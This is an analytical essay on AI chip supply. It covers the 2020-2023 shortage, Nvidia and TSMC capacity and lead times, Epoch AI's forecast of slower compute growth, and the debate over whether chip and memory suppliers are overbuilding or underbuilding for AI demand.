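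Chipmakers had also built little capacity for the kinds of chip that ran out. The Commerce Department found the worst shortages in microcontrollers, analog chips and optical sensors, nearly all made on processes of 40 nanometres and older. (The number labels the generation of the process, and smaller is newer. The most advanced processes were then at 5.) Old fabs that have already paid off their construction costs sell these chips cheaply, so a new fab struggles to compete on price. The equipment for older processes was already hard to get before 2020. The shortage lasted about two years, whereas with spare capacity the rebound in car orders might have caused only a few bad months.

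### What happened to AI compute

Epoch AI has estimated the total computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips in operation each quarter. It starts from Nvidia's revenue, uses a dataset of known AI data centres to work out which chips customers were installing, and subtracts chips that have probably failed. The table shows its year-end totals, converted into H100-equivalents.

| Year | Chip market | Installed Nvidia compute, end of year | Growth over the year |
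|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Before the shortage | 54,000 | 2.1× |
| 2020 | Shortage begins | 136,000 | 2.5× |
| 2021 | Shortage | 332,000 | 2.4× |
| 2022 | Shortage, then the turn | 852,000 | 2.6× |
| 2023 | Glut | 1,420,000 | 1.7× |

The shortage had no visible effect on installed compute, which grew faster in each shortage year than in 2019. Nvidia's data-centre revenue also grew, and in the quarter to July 2022 it was 61% higher than a year earlier, when the average wait for a chip was already well above normal.

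The slower growth in 2023 is harder to interpret, because the rush for H100s also happened that year. In the older series, about half of the compute added over 2022 and 2023 arrived in 2022, compared with only about a fifth in a newer set of estimates from Epoch AI, which begins in 2022 and counts sales by type of chip. One reason for the difference is that the older series assumes chips start work three months after their sale, which moves some late-2023 sales into 2024. It also relies on a dataset that covers only about 20% of Nvidia's spending total.

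These are the newer estimates of Nvidia's quarterly sales:

| Quarter | AI chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 |
| Q3 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 |
| Q4 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 |
| Q1 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 |

Nvidia's revenue supports this version. Its data-centre business took in between $3.6 billion and about $3.8 billion in each of the four quarters to January 2023, and revenue in the last of them fell 6% from the previous quarter, as TechPowerUp reported. In the quarter to October 2023 it took in $14.5 billion.

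The interruption came as the chip market turned from shortage to glut, and it affected the amount of new compute being added, not the amount already installed. Over those nine months, the number of chips Nvidia sold per quarter fell by a third, but their combined computing power rose by more than a quarter because customers were moving to the H100, which does the work of about three of the older A100s.

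Neither a shortage nor a glut fully explains the pause. Nvidia said in August 2022 that supply disruptions had held back data-centre sales and pushed some orders into the next quarter. It also said that sales to large Chinese internet companies had fallen because of China's economy, and that its inventory charge was "primarily" for data-centre and gaming products. The company therefore had too many of some data-centre parts while it couldn't deliver others. In October the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia began selling a slower version of the A100 there. Some customers were probably also waiting for the H100.

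The pause had little lasting effect on Nvidia's sales. If sales, measured in H100-equivalents, had grown steadily at 2.5× a year from the second quarter of 2022, Nvidia would have sold about 100,000 more H100-equivalents by the first quarter of 2023 than it did. Actual sales were back above that path in the second quarter of 2023, and by the end of the third they had made up the shortfall. The recovery was mostly due to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Without it, Nvidia might never have recovered the lost sales, but the cause would then have been weak demand.

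These figures cover only Nvidia. Google's TPUs don't show a glut either, at least in 2023, when quarterly shipments rose from about 25,000 to 84,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5× a year since 2019, although a long-run average could hide a short pause.

### Why AI chips came through

AI chips weren't made on the production lines that ran short. TSMC made the A100 on a 7-nanometre process and the H100 on a newer one, while the Commerce Department's list of scarce chips covers processes of 40 nanometres and larger. AI servers do contain analog chips and other basic parts, which probably explains some of Nvidia's supply disruptions, but a server maker needs few of them and can pay almost any price.

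High margins also gave Nvidia an advantage. In early 2022 the company kept about 65 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, and Epoch AI assumes a price of around $12,000 for an A100. With that much profit on each chip, it made sense for Nvidia to pay to secure supply. By July 2022 it had prepaid suppliers $3.1 billion on top of its purchase commitments, whereas carmakers had cancelled orders.

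A less obvious reason, perhaps the most important, is that AI chips made up a tiny share of the factories' output. About 60 chips the size of an A100 fit on a wafer. Even if half of them had failed, the 226,000 AI chips Nvidia sold in the second quarter of 2022 would have taken fewer than 8,000 wafers. TSMC shipped more than 3 million wafers that quarter. AI's share of the 7-nanometre lines was higher, but probably only about 1%. TSMC could have doubled Nvidia's supply with almost no effect on phone makers.

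HBM was in a similar position. SK hynix, then Nvidia's only supplier of the newest type, sold more than five times as much of it in 2023 as in 2022, despite heavy losses. Samsung spent 48.4 trillion won on its chip division in 2023, more than three times what the division lost, and some of the money went into expanding HBM production (Samsung, 2024). When AI demand surged, the memory makers had idle wafer capacity and a strong incentive to use it for something profitable.

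### How far the episode carries over to AI's supply today

Of these reasons, the small size of AI's orders applies least today. The world added about 2.7 million H100-equivalents a quarter in 2025, compared with Nvidia's sales of 71,000 a quarter in mid-2022. The number of wafers has grown much less, because newer chips get more computing power out of each wafer, but TSMC and the memory makers now plan their factories around AI demand. In 2023 Nvidia could triple the number of chips it sold within three quarters because it needed so little of any supplier's capacity, which is no longer the case.

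The shortage is therefore weak evidence about AI's future. It happened on older, low-margin processes where nobody had wanted to build, and the AI industry now has nearly the reverse problem of very profitable products and factories that can't expand fast enough. AI compute grew 2.4× in 2021, but that doesn't show what would happen if the leading edge, HBM or advanced packaging ran short in the same way. It does show that the industry can be short of one kind of chip for two years while the supply of another kind multiplies, so "the chip shortage" is too broad a term to be useful here.

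The behaviour of buyers carries over better to AI. When waits were long, Nvidia committed to more supply than it needed, even though it knew more about its customers than most companies do. AI developers and cloud companies that fear being left without chips have the same incentive to over-order today, and much more money. If they order too much, then judging by 2022, the correction will come within a quarter or two and suppliers will learn of it late. A pause in orders would also do more damage than it did then, because chipmakers now have fewer other customers large enough to fill the gap.

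Memory is the closest link between the 2020–2023 cycle and the current AI boom. AI now depends for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the same companies that lost billions in 2023. They make HBM from the same kind of wafers as ordinary memory, so their losses affected how much new capacity they were willing to build afterwards.

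## How long new chip capacity takes, and whether that slows growth

When a chipmaker decides to expand, the extra chips take years to arrive. In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion on capacity that year, more than half of what it had spent in the previous three years combined. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that this money would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC meant the money to raise output in 2028 and 2029.

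On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. By his count, adding capacity on an existing manufacturing process takes three to five years. The five to seven years he gave on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) includes developing a new process.

### From a permit to a working chip

A new fab first needs permits. In the United States, state and local governments issue most environmental permits and the federal government issues less than 5%, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. A project that also needs a federal environmental review can wait far longer. Epoch AI notes that these reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though it expects them to be less of an obstacle now. TSMC has moved much faster at its existing Arizona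 site, where it was applying for permits for a fourth fab in January 2026 and had begun preparing the ground by July, as Monica Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

Builders then put up the shell and fit out the clean room, the air-filtered hall where the tools stand. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 new fabs between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, a little under two years. Fabs in Japan were quickest at 584 days, followed by those in South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. Fabs in the Americas took 736 days and those in Southeast Asia 781.

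The United States has also become slower. Its fabs took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's took 642. On the 2010s figures, an American fab takes about 1.4 times as long as a Taiwanese one, while Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that it takes twice as long. VerWey's averages are only a rough guide to a leading-edge project because they cover old and new processes and leave out expansions of existing fabs, which is how TSMC often grows.

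The shell accounts for 20–40% of a new fab's cost, and tools account for most of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers wait 12–18 months for tools. They can order them while the building goes up, so the wait lengthens the project only if they order late or the toolmaker delivers late. In June 2026 Wei said that TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips, and that toolmakers blamed a shortage of components from their own suppliers (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans, but by October the company was again describing tool supply as tight.

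TSMC's second Arizona fab gives an idea of how long installation takes. The building was complete by January 2026, and TSMC planned to start moving tools in during the last quarter of the year. It has since brought volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to Zhang's Chinese report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. That leaves seven to eleven months to install the tools, run test wafers and qualify the fab, which means showing customers that its chips meet their specifications.

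Qualification takes much longer if the customer is new to the process. Wei said in January that designers need two to three years to make full use of an advanced process, and then another one to two years to ramp up the product. An AI chip designer that can't get enough wafers from TSMC therefore can't simply move its order to Samsung or Intel for next year.

During the ramp, the fab adds tools and raises its yield, the share of chips that work. If yield rises from 50% to 75%, the same wafers produce 50% more working chips. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, entered volume production at the end of 2025. Zheng (2026) reports that N2 brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. Zheng also reports that TSMC expects N2 output to double in 2027.

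Even in a fully ramped fab, a leading-edge wafer spends roughly three to four months in production, and packaging and testing add several weeks. TSMC's inventory, which includes half-finished wafers, equaled 87 days of production in mid-2026. If another three months pass between a chip's sale and its use, as Epoch AI assumes, an order to an existing fab takes most of a year to become usable compute.

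### New fabs, upgrades and packaging lines

TSMC's recent projects vary more than Wei's rule suggests.

| Project | Milestone | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | Announced in 2020 | Late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building complete by January 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan (Taiwan), new 3-nanometre fab | Announced in April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, another 3-nanometre fab | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
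| Kumamoto (Japan), second fab | Under construction in January 2026 | 2028 |
| Arizona, fifth fab | Broke ground in December 2026 | No public date |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years from announcement to volume production. TrendForce reported that it fell a year behind schedule, and that Intel's fab in Ohio and Samsung's in Texas were also late. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) found no production date for the new fab in the company's announcement. If it takes as long as the average American fab did in the 2010s, it would start producing in mid-2029 and reach full output a year or two later.

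In Tainan, TSMC is promising chips 15 to 20 months after its October announcement, which Liu also reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. That is less time than Wei allows for construction alone. TSMC had probably done much of the preparation before it announced the fab, and it is building next to its other fabs, with power, water and suppliers nearby. Announcement dates can therefore make Taiwan look faster than it is. The April announcement is a more extreme case, with production due within about a year.

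Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, mostly to order and install tools. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). This is even quicker, with no new building and few new machines needed, but it leaves TSMC with less 5-nanometre capacity, which AI chips also use. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the 5-nanometre share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell from 36% to 28%, while the 3-nanometre share rose from 25% to 33%.

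TSMC can also get more wafers out of its existing tools, and Wei said this would be its main source of extra output in 2026 and 2027. The gains are small next to the growth of AI. He mentioned that using AI in TSMC's fabs had raised productivity by 1% or 2%.

A packaging line needs less exacting tools than a fab and can go into an older building. TSMC is closing two old fabs and plans to use the space to support its leading-edge business. Adding lines of an existing type should therefore take closer to the time needed for an upgrade than for a new fab. A new packaging method takes longer because the company has to prove it first. In April 2026 TSMC was building a pilot line for CoPoS, a successor to CoWoS, and Wei expected production "a couple of years later".

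### What a lag does when demand multiplies

If demand multiplies by $G$ each year and new capacity takes $L$ years to start producing, a supplier has to plan now for demand $G^L$ times as large as today's. For example, in a market that grows 5% a year, a supplier with a three-year lag has to plan for demand about 16% above today's.

| Yearly growth in demand | 2-year lag | 3-year lag | 5-year lag |
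|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.3× | 3.4× | 7.6× |
| 2× | 4× | 8× | 32× |
| 2.5× | 6.3× | 15.6× | 98× |

If sales of AI compute keep growing at roughly their recent rate of 2.5× a year, a supplier that takes three years to add capacity would need to commit now to nearly 16 times its present output to keep up, or about 98 times if it takes five years.

Forecasting errors compound in the same way. A supplier that builds for 2.5× annual growth when demand grows only 2× a year has 56% too much capacity after two years, nearly twice what it needs after three, and three times after five. Suppliers with long lead times therefore have good reason to build less capacity than their customers ask for.

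A constant lag in building capacity doesn't by itself lower the growth rate. If demand grew 2.5× a year and the lag were three years, a supplier that built only for current demand would leave buyers severely short, but its output would still grow 2.5× a year. Growth slows if the lag gets longer, or if suppliers become less willing or less able to pay for the next expansion.

TSMC's capacity is short today partly because its capital spending stayed flat from 2023 to 2024, just as the rush for AI chips began. It spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce, and its 2023–2025 total of $101 billion implies about $30 billion in 2023. Because construction takes two to three years, the 2023 and 2024 budgets determined much of the capacity TSMC has now. It has raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion, but that can't add much output until 2028.

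### Why AI needs fewer extra wafers than this

The figures in the table are for computing power, and AI compute can grow much faster than the number of wafers. If performance per chip keeps rising 1.6× a year, compute growth of 2.5× a year needs 2.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.56 times as many chips each year. That compounds to 3.8 times as many chips over three years and 9.3 times as many over five, compared with 15.6 and 98 times if performance per chip stayed flat.

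This is probably too generous, because some of the gain came from putting more silicon into each chip package, which uses up more of the wafer. Better manufacturing processes contribute little now. TSMC expects its A14 process, due about three years after N2, to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area, or about 6% more a year. A14 chips will also use less power, but most of the improvement has to come from design. If computing power per wafer rises only 1.3× a year, AI will need about seven times as many wafers after three years.

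AI can also take wafers from other products. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to a Korean report on its October earnings call (Park, 2026). That is too slow to explain why AI compute has grown 2.5× a year. Most of the growth in AI compute came from better chips and from AI's rising share of wafers.

AI's share of suitable wafers still has some room to rise. AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing in AI data centres, brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If AI uses a fifth of all suitable wafers and needs 1.56 times as many each year, it would take every wafer in about three and a half years with no new capacity, or in about six years if suitable capacity grew 20% a year. In practice the limit would come earlier, since phone makers will pay a lot to keep some of their supply. Smartphones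 fell from 26% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 21% in the third, while the segment that includes AI chips rose from 61% to 68%.

TSMC's revenue forecast gives a rough idea of how much growth it is planning for. In January it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, or about 1.57× a year. Part of that growth will come from higher prices. If prices rise 10% a year, the number of wafers would grow about 1.43× a year. AI compute would then grow about 2.3× a year, close to its recent pace, if computing power per wafer improves 1.6× a year, and about 1.9× if it improves only 1.3×. In July Wei said that the forecast had become too low, but he did not give a new one.

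Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* reports that TSMC plans to grow capacity on N2 and its successor A16 by 70% a year through 2028. If that is right, AI should have room to grow at least this fast. However, new processes always grow quickly from a small base, and phones compete for the same wafers.

### Epoch AI's case for a slowdown

These calculations assume that someone keeps paying for the next round on time. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that investors won't. Their argument concerns the total compute of a single AI developer, such as OpenAI.

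The first is about risk. Nobody knows what returns a thousandfold increase in compute would bring, though investors could in theory pay for it at once if more compute reliably brought more profit. The second phase of Colossus, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect compute to grow in tenfold steps, with a wait after each to see how the resulting products sell.

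The second part is that each round takes longer than the one before, because a larger project runs into slower kinds of construction.

| Developer's spending on compute | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
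| $30 billion | Upgrade a fab significantly | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Later in the same article, they consider the possibility that it adds "4 months instead of 8 months", as if eight months had been their main estimate. The table fits the one-year figure better, since the lead time rises by about four and a half years between $30 million and $300 billion, or four tenfold steps.

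OpenAI, for example, had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. Its estimated growth rate is 2.2× a year, based on spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, reaching $1 trillion, or 67 times as much, would take about 5.3 years, until late 2030.

One way to arrive at their later date, around 2035, is as follows. After $s$ years of growth on the old trend, compute has multiplied by $2.2^s$, so the lead time has lengthened by $\log_{10}(2.2^s) \approx 0.34s$ years. Suppose that investors wait out this extra time whenever they would have added another year's worth of growth. The delays then accumulate, and the time it takes to reach the same point is

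$$t = s + \int_0^s 0.34\,u\,du = s + 0.17s^2.$$

For $s = 5.3$, this gives about 10.2 years, ending in late 2035. Growth falls from 2.2× a year at the start to about 1.5× when OpenAI has $150 billion of compute, and to 1.3× at $1 trillion.

The result depends heavily on how often investors stop to wait. If they committed to each project early enough, the delay would be only the added lead time, 1.8 years over a 67-fold increase. The table shows when a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in each case.

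| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Investors commit early | Investors wait at every step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2030 |
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2032 | 2034 |
| 1 year | 2032 | 2035 |

If investors waited only once per tenfold increase, which is closer to how Edelman and Ho describe their behaviour, the date would be about 2033, even if each wait added a full year. Their assumptions therefore support a delay of two or three years better than a delay of five.

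Despite the slowdown, Edelman and Ho think developers could keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

### The forecast's record so far

It is too early to test the forecast well with spending data. On the old trend, $15 billion of compute in mid-2025 grows to about $45 billion in December 2026, compared with about $38 billion on the slower path to 2035. That gap is no larger than the uncertainty in outside estimates of how much compute OpenAI owns, so it would be hard to tell the two paths apart even with good figures for its spending.

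Other evidence shows no slowdown so far. OpenAI's compute has grown 4× a year, with little sign that lead times are holding it back. That figure isn't directly comparable with 2.2×, because it measures chips rather than dollars, and a dollar buys more computing power each year. OpenAI projects a slowdown around 2028, which is the sort of behaviour Edelman and Ho predicted, though cost alone could explain it.

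The need for new fabs came sooner than Edelman and Ho's table suggests. They expected a developer to need new fabs at around $300 billion of compute, but TSMC was short of capacity and building new 3-nanometre fabs when OpenAI probably had a small fraction of that. Several developers and cloud companies are buying at once, and together they reach the limits of existing fabs long before any one of them would, a possibility Edelman and Ho mention in a footnote. This combined demand makes the supply chain's lead times matter earlier, and it means no single developer can stop the new fabs by being cautious.

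### Can companies shorten the wait?

Companies overlap their projects, which is the strongest reason to doubt a five-year slip. In December 2026 TSMC had reached the tool stage at its second Arizona fab, was building the third, had begun site work for the fourth and had just broken ground on the fifth. Zhang reports nearly 25 projects under way worldwide, while Zheng reports nearly 20 fabs. A company that starts a fab every year can open one every year, even if each takes four years. TSMC is also paying for the fabs of 2028 before anyone knows how much money AI will earn in 2027. Edelman and Ho thought this kind of early commitment unlikely.

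But TSMC hasn't committed to everything it has announced. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. When analysts asked for dates, Wei said there was no firm schedule and that timing would depend on the market and customer demand. TSMC is expanding in stages, so it can leave the later fabs unbuilt if AI revenue disappoints, although the stages overlap more than Edelman and Ho assumed.

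Chipmakers can also do the cheaper parts of a new fab early. Land and permits cost little compared with tools, and the shell is at most 40% of the total cost. A chipmaker with finished shells in reserve can wait for clearer signs of demand before buying tools, which brings its lead time closer to the two years an upgrade takes. TSMC bought a second large plot in Arizona in January 2026, and in April it was speeding up its clean-room construction. However, toolmakers would then get larger orders at shorter notice, and they have long lead times of their own.

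Some buyers plan much further ahead than one round of investment. When Wei asked a large cloud company whether it would have enough electricity for its data centres, it said it had begun working on power five or six years earlier. Such a company has cash from other businesses and doesn't need to show investors a profit on each cluster before it orders the next. Developers that depend on outside money, like OpenAI, fit Edelman and Ho's description better, though they can rent compute from cloud companies that have already built it.

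Faster construction helps data centres more than fabs. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Very strong demand led TSMC to bring forward production at its second Arizona fab, but only within a window of a few months, and long after it had finished the building. Wei has repeatedly said that there are no shortcuts to building a fab. He has an interest in discouraging competitors, but the history of the industry supports him. VerWey's averages for Taiwan barely changed in thirty years, from 610 days in the 1990s to 642 in the 2010s.

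Edelman and Ho also consider whether robots might speed up construction and AI systems might design better projects, but they call this very speculative. Automation would have a hard time helping this decade because fabs that will reach full output in 2030 have to start construction by about 2027. Robots that arrive in 2028 could shorten those fabs' ramp to full output, but not their construction.

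## Whether suppliers are building too much or too little for AI

Suppliers' decisions about what to build now will largely determine how many chips AI developers can buy in 2028 and 2029. Some supply-chain researchers expect suppliers to build too much, as they did in 2022, while some industry analysts expect them to build too little, partly because the last glut cost them so much. Another glut would make compute cheap for a while and then discourage suppliers from building, whereas steady under-building would hold AI's growth down throughout.

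### The case for a glut

Jan Fransoo and several co-authors simulated the AI chip supply chain for a book chapter published in 2026. Gad Allon describes their findings in *AI's Great Infrastructure Boom* (December 2025). After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, cloud companies tried to buy every high-end Nvidia chip they could get. When shortages followed, buyers ordered more, but many of the chips they ordered in 2023 arrived only in 2024 or 2025. In the simulation, orders and deliveries swing widely and out of step with each other. Overcapacity and unstable prices appear by 2025, conditions remain unstable for three or four years, and sustained growth begins after 2030.

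*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (2026), a joint statement by Fransoo, Allon and others, connects this with the capacity cycle, which economists also call the pork cycle. Farmers raise more pigs when pork is expensive, the extra pigs all reach the market together, and the price collapses. Farmers then cut back until pork is scarce again. The swings in chip supply can last for years because factories take longer to build than pigs take to raise.

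Whether such a cycle produces a glut depends on how demand changes while new capacity is being built. Suppose demand for a chip jumps from 100 units a year to 130, and new capacity takes three years to arrive. Each year, suppliers order enough capacity to close that year's shortage without counting what they already have on order, the same mistake players make in the beer game.

| Year | Demand stays at 130 | Capacity | Demand grows 30% a year | Capacity |
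|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 286 | 130 |
| 5 | 130 | 190 | 483 | 319 |
| 8 | 130 | 190 | 1,060 | 811 |

If demand stays flat, the suppliers order the missing 30 units three times over and end up with 46% too much capacity. If demand keeps growing, the same ordering never catches up, and capacity settles at about two-thirds of demand. Suppliers who accounted for their outstanding orders would avoid the glut when demand was flat, but they would do worse when it was growing, with capacity at only 46% of demand. Allon thinks strong growth makes the cycle larger without changing its timing much. In this example growth does change the timing, because the glut doesn't come until growth stops.

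Allon also notes that chips, data centres and electricity expand at different speeds. He estimates that a large data centre takes one to two years to build, while extra grid capacity can take three to five years or longer. If a finished building has to wait for its power connection, the owner may postpone ordering the chips meant for it. Chip orders would then drop suddenly even though demand for AI had not fallen.

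He gives about as much space to reasons that overbuilding may be less likely or less harmful. People have only begun to use AI, so surplus capacity may find a use later, as the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s eventually did. Most of the money comes from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which can afford a few years of low returns and are investing partly to stay ahead of rivals. Very few companies can build leading-edge fabs, so each can roughly see what the others are adding. Cloud companies can also rent one customer's idle chips to another.

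The memory market is a reason to doubt that a few large firms will avoid overbuilding, since three companies dominate it and they still had a glut in 2023. Renting out idle chips helps a customer that has ordered too much, unless all the others have too. The comparison with fibre is too favourable to chips, because a cable stays useful for decades while a chip has to compete with newer ones. But old AI chips have held their value better than many people expected. According to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, OpenAI's finance chief said in November 2025 that the company was still using Nvidia chips from 2020 to run its consumer models.

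Allon concludes that AI is both in a bullwhip cycle and at the start of a lasting build-out. He suggests this may lead to a mild oversupply in the late 2020s, followed by more growth in the 2030s.

### The glut is late

Fransoo and colleagues expected overcapacity by 2025, but AI chips are still scarce at the end of 2026. In July, Wei told investors that the gap between demand and supply was "so big", and that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. SiliconANGLE cites an industry forecast of about $1.51 trillion in chip sales for 2026, up from about $800 billion in 2025. Factories can't come close to doubling their output in a year, so much of that increase must come from higher prices.

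Rental prices are further evidence of a shortage. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (an interview from March 2026), Dylan Patel says it costs a cloud company about $1.40 an hour to own and run an H100 over five years. In 2024 one might have rented for $2 an hour. He calculates that if suppliers could make unlimited numbers of newer chips, an H100 should be worth about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. But he has seen AI labs agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour on contracts of two or three years.

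These prices show that the predicted date was wrong, but they don't rule out a later glut. In 2022, the average wait for a chip peaked just as Nvidia's gaming sales were collapsing. High prices also set off the building in a pork cycle, so a shortage this severe makes a glut more likely.

If suppliers are building too much, the excess would probably appear in 2028 or later. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* gives TSMC's 2026–2027 expansions as an example of overshoot, but TSMC's larger recent budgets won't add much output before 2028.

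### Suppliers who build less than customers want

Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centres, thinks the supply chain is instead building too little. In his account, OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they need, but Nvidia expects slightly less from AI than they do, so it builds slightly less than they need. Its suppliers build a little less again, and some build only half of what they should.

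Shortfalls compound along the supply chain. If each of four suppliers in a row builds for 10% less than its customer wants, the last one builds for 66% of the original need. If each builds for 20% less, the last one builds for 41%.

This can happen alongside the bullwhip effect, though it looks like the reverse. Buyers may exaggerate this quarter's orders to get a bigger share of scarce chips, while suppliers, knowing this, discount those orders when deciding how many fabs to build. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that chip managers' real view of demand is "precisely zero". Ben Bajarin of the consultancy Creative Strategies said in the same article that companies fear being stuck with capacity they can't use in seven or eight years.

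Wei says TSMC discounts its customers' forecasts. He said in July that he believes each customer is telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, several AI companies may each plan on winning a large share of the same market, and they can't all succeed. TSMC therefore applies its own judgment to the total, though Wei admitted that this judgment might be wrong. It also checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. Patel adds that TSMC is keener to supply makers of ordinary processors, from whom it expects steadier growth, than makers of AI chips.

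TSMC's spending until 2025 fits the idea of a cautious supplier. In January 2026, TSMC told investors that it had invested $167 billion over five years. Subtracting the $101 billion it spent in the last three leaves $66 billion for 2021 and 2022, an average of $33 billion a year. TSMC's flat budgets in 2023 and 2024 were therefore smaller than its pandemic spending, and it didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025.

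In 2025 TSMC's operations brought in 2.3 trillion New Taiwan dollars and it invested 1.3 trillion, so it could have invested about 40% more and still paid its dividend. It has instead kept its investment roughly in line with its sales. techsoda, in *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, puts the share at around 30% of revenue over three years, and TSMC's own figures give about 33% for 2024, 34% for 2025 and 34–36% for the 2026 plan. This policy is safe, but it means TSMC mostly expands after its customers have grown, which is slow when demand is multiplying. Each dollar also buys less capacity than it did, because 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity.

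TSMC has since become bolder. Its 2026 budget of $60–64 billion is above the $53.6 billion that analysts had expected before July, according to S&P Global (2026). In October, Wei said he didn't intend to leave business for others, and TSMC declined to give a figure for 2027. Zhang reports that analysts expect $75 billion on average for that year, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. If the average is right, TSMC will invest about $137 billion in 2026 and 2027, over a third more than in the previous three years combined.

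Patel's account therefore fits 2023 to 2025 better than the present. TSMC did underestimate demand in 2026, raising its forecast of that year's revenue growth from close to 30% in January to about 44% in October. But companies like to give investors forecasts they can beat, so the increase is weak evidence that TSMC's building plans are still too small.

Patel also has a commercial interest, since SemiAnalysis sells the data behind his estimates. When his interviewer asked how much capacity Google would have by the end of 2027, he answered, "Buy my data." Investors pay for forecasts of scarcity and for warnings of a bubble, so anyone who sells forecasts gains by sounding surer than the evidence allows. Bank analysts like Rasgon are in a similar position. Patel may still be right, and TSMC's accounts support him on the point that is easiest to check. His figures for private contracts and rental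 deals are harder to check.

### How the 2023 glut became the 2026 shortage

Memory is the clearest case of a past glut limiting AI now. Memory makers lost roughly $23 billion in 2023, and Patel says they responded by not building new fabs. Prices recovered slowly and didn't become really attractive until 2025.

By 2024 there were signs that AI would need far more memory. Models had begun to reason at length before answering, and longer reasoning takes more memory because the model has to store the text it is working on. Patel says SemiAnalysis was pointing this out at the time. Memory prices took about a year to reflect the extra demand, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building fabs. A fab takes about two years to build, so Patel expects little new space for tools until late 2027 or 2028.

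Tom's Hardware reports that Micron told customers it could meet only about half to two-thirds of the demand it expected from its most important buyers. By mid-2026, memory was so profitable that TSMC's Wei said he was jealous of one memory maker's 86% gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs. TSMC's gross margin was about 68%.

If memory makers had started new fabs in mid-2024, when the case for more memory was already fairly clear, those fabs would have opened in mid-2026, about a year and a half earlier than now expected. The 2023 losses may not explain the whole delay, since the makers could have misjudged AI demand even if they had been profitable. They also did not stop investing altogether. Samsung spent heavily on its chip division in 2023. That money could pay for new tools in existing buildings, but those buildings are now filling up. Micron has bought an older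 fab in Taiwan from another chipmaker, and SK hynix and Samsung are trying to get more output from their existing sites.

AI developers feel this shortage mainly through prices, because they can outbid almost everyone else. Patel says a gigabyte of ordinary memory has risen from $3–4 to about $12, which adds roughly $100 to the cost of an iPhone. Makers of cheap phones have less profit to absorb the increase. He projects that the world will make about 800 million smartphones in 2026, down from 1.1 billion, and perhaps 500–600 million in 2027. TSMC made a much weaker claim, telling investors that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets.

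Higher prices still slow AI down. Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026. If memory prices doubled again and other prices didn't change, the same hardware would cost about 30% more, and a fixed budget would buy about 23% less of it.

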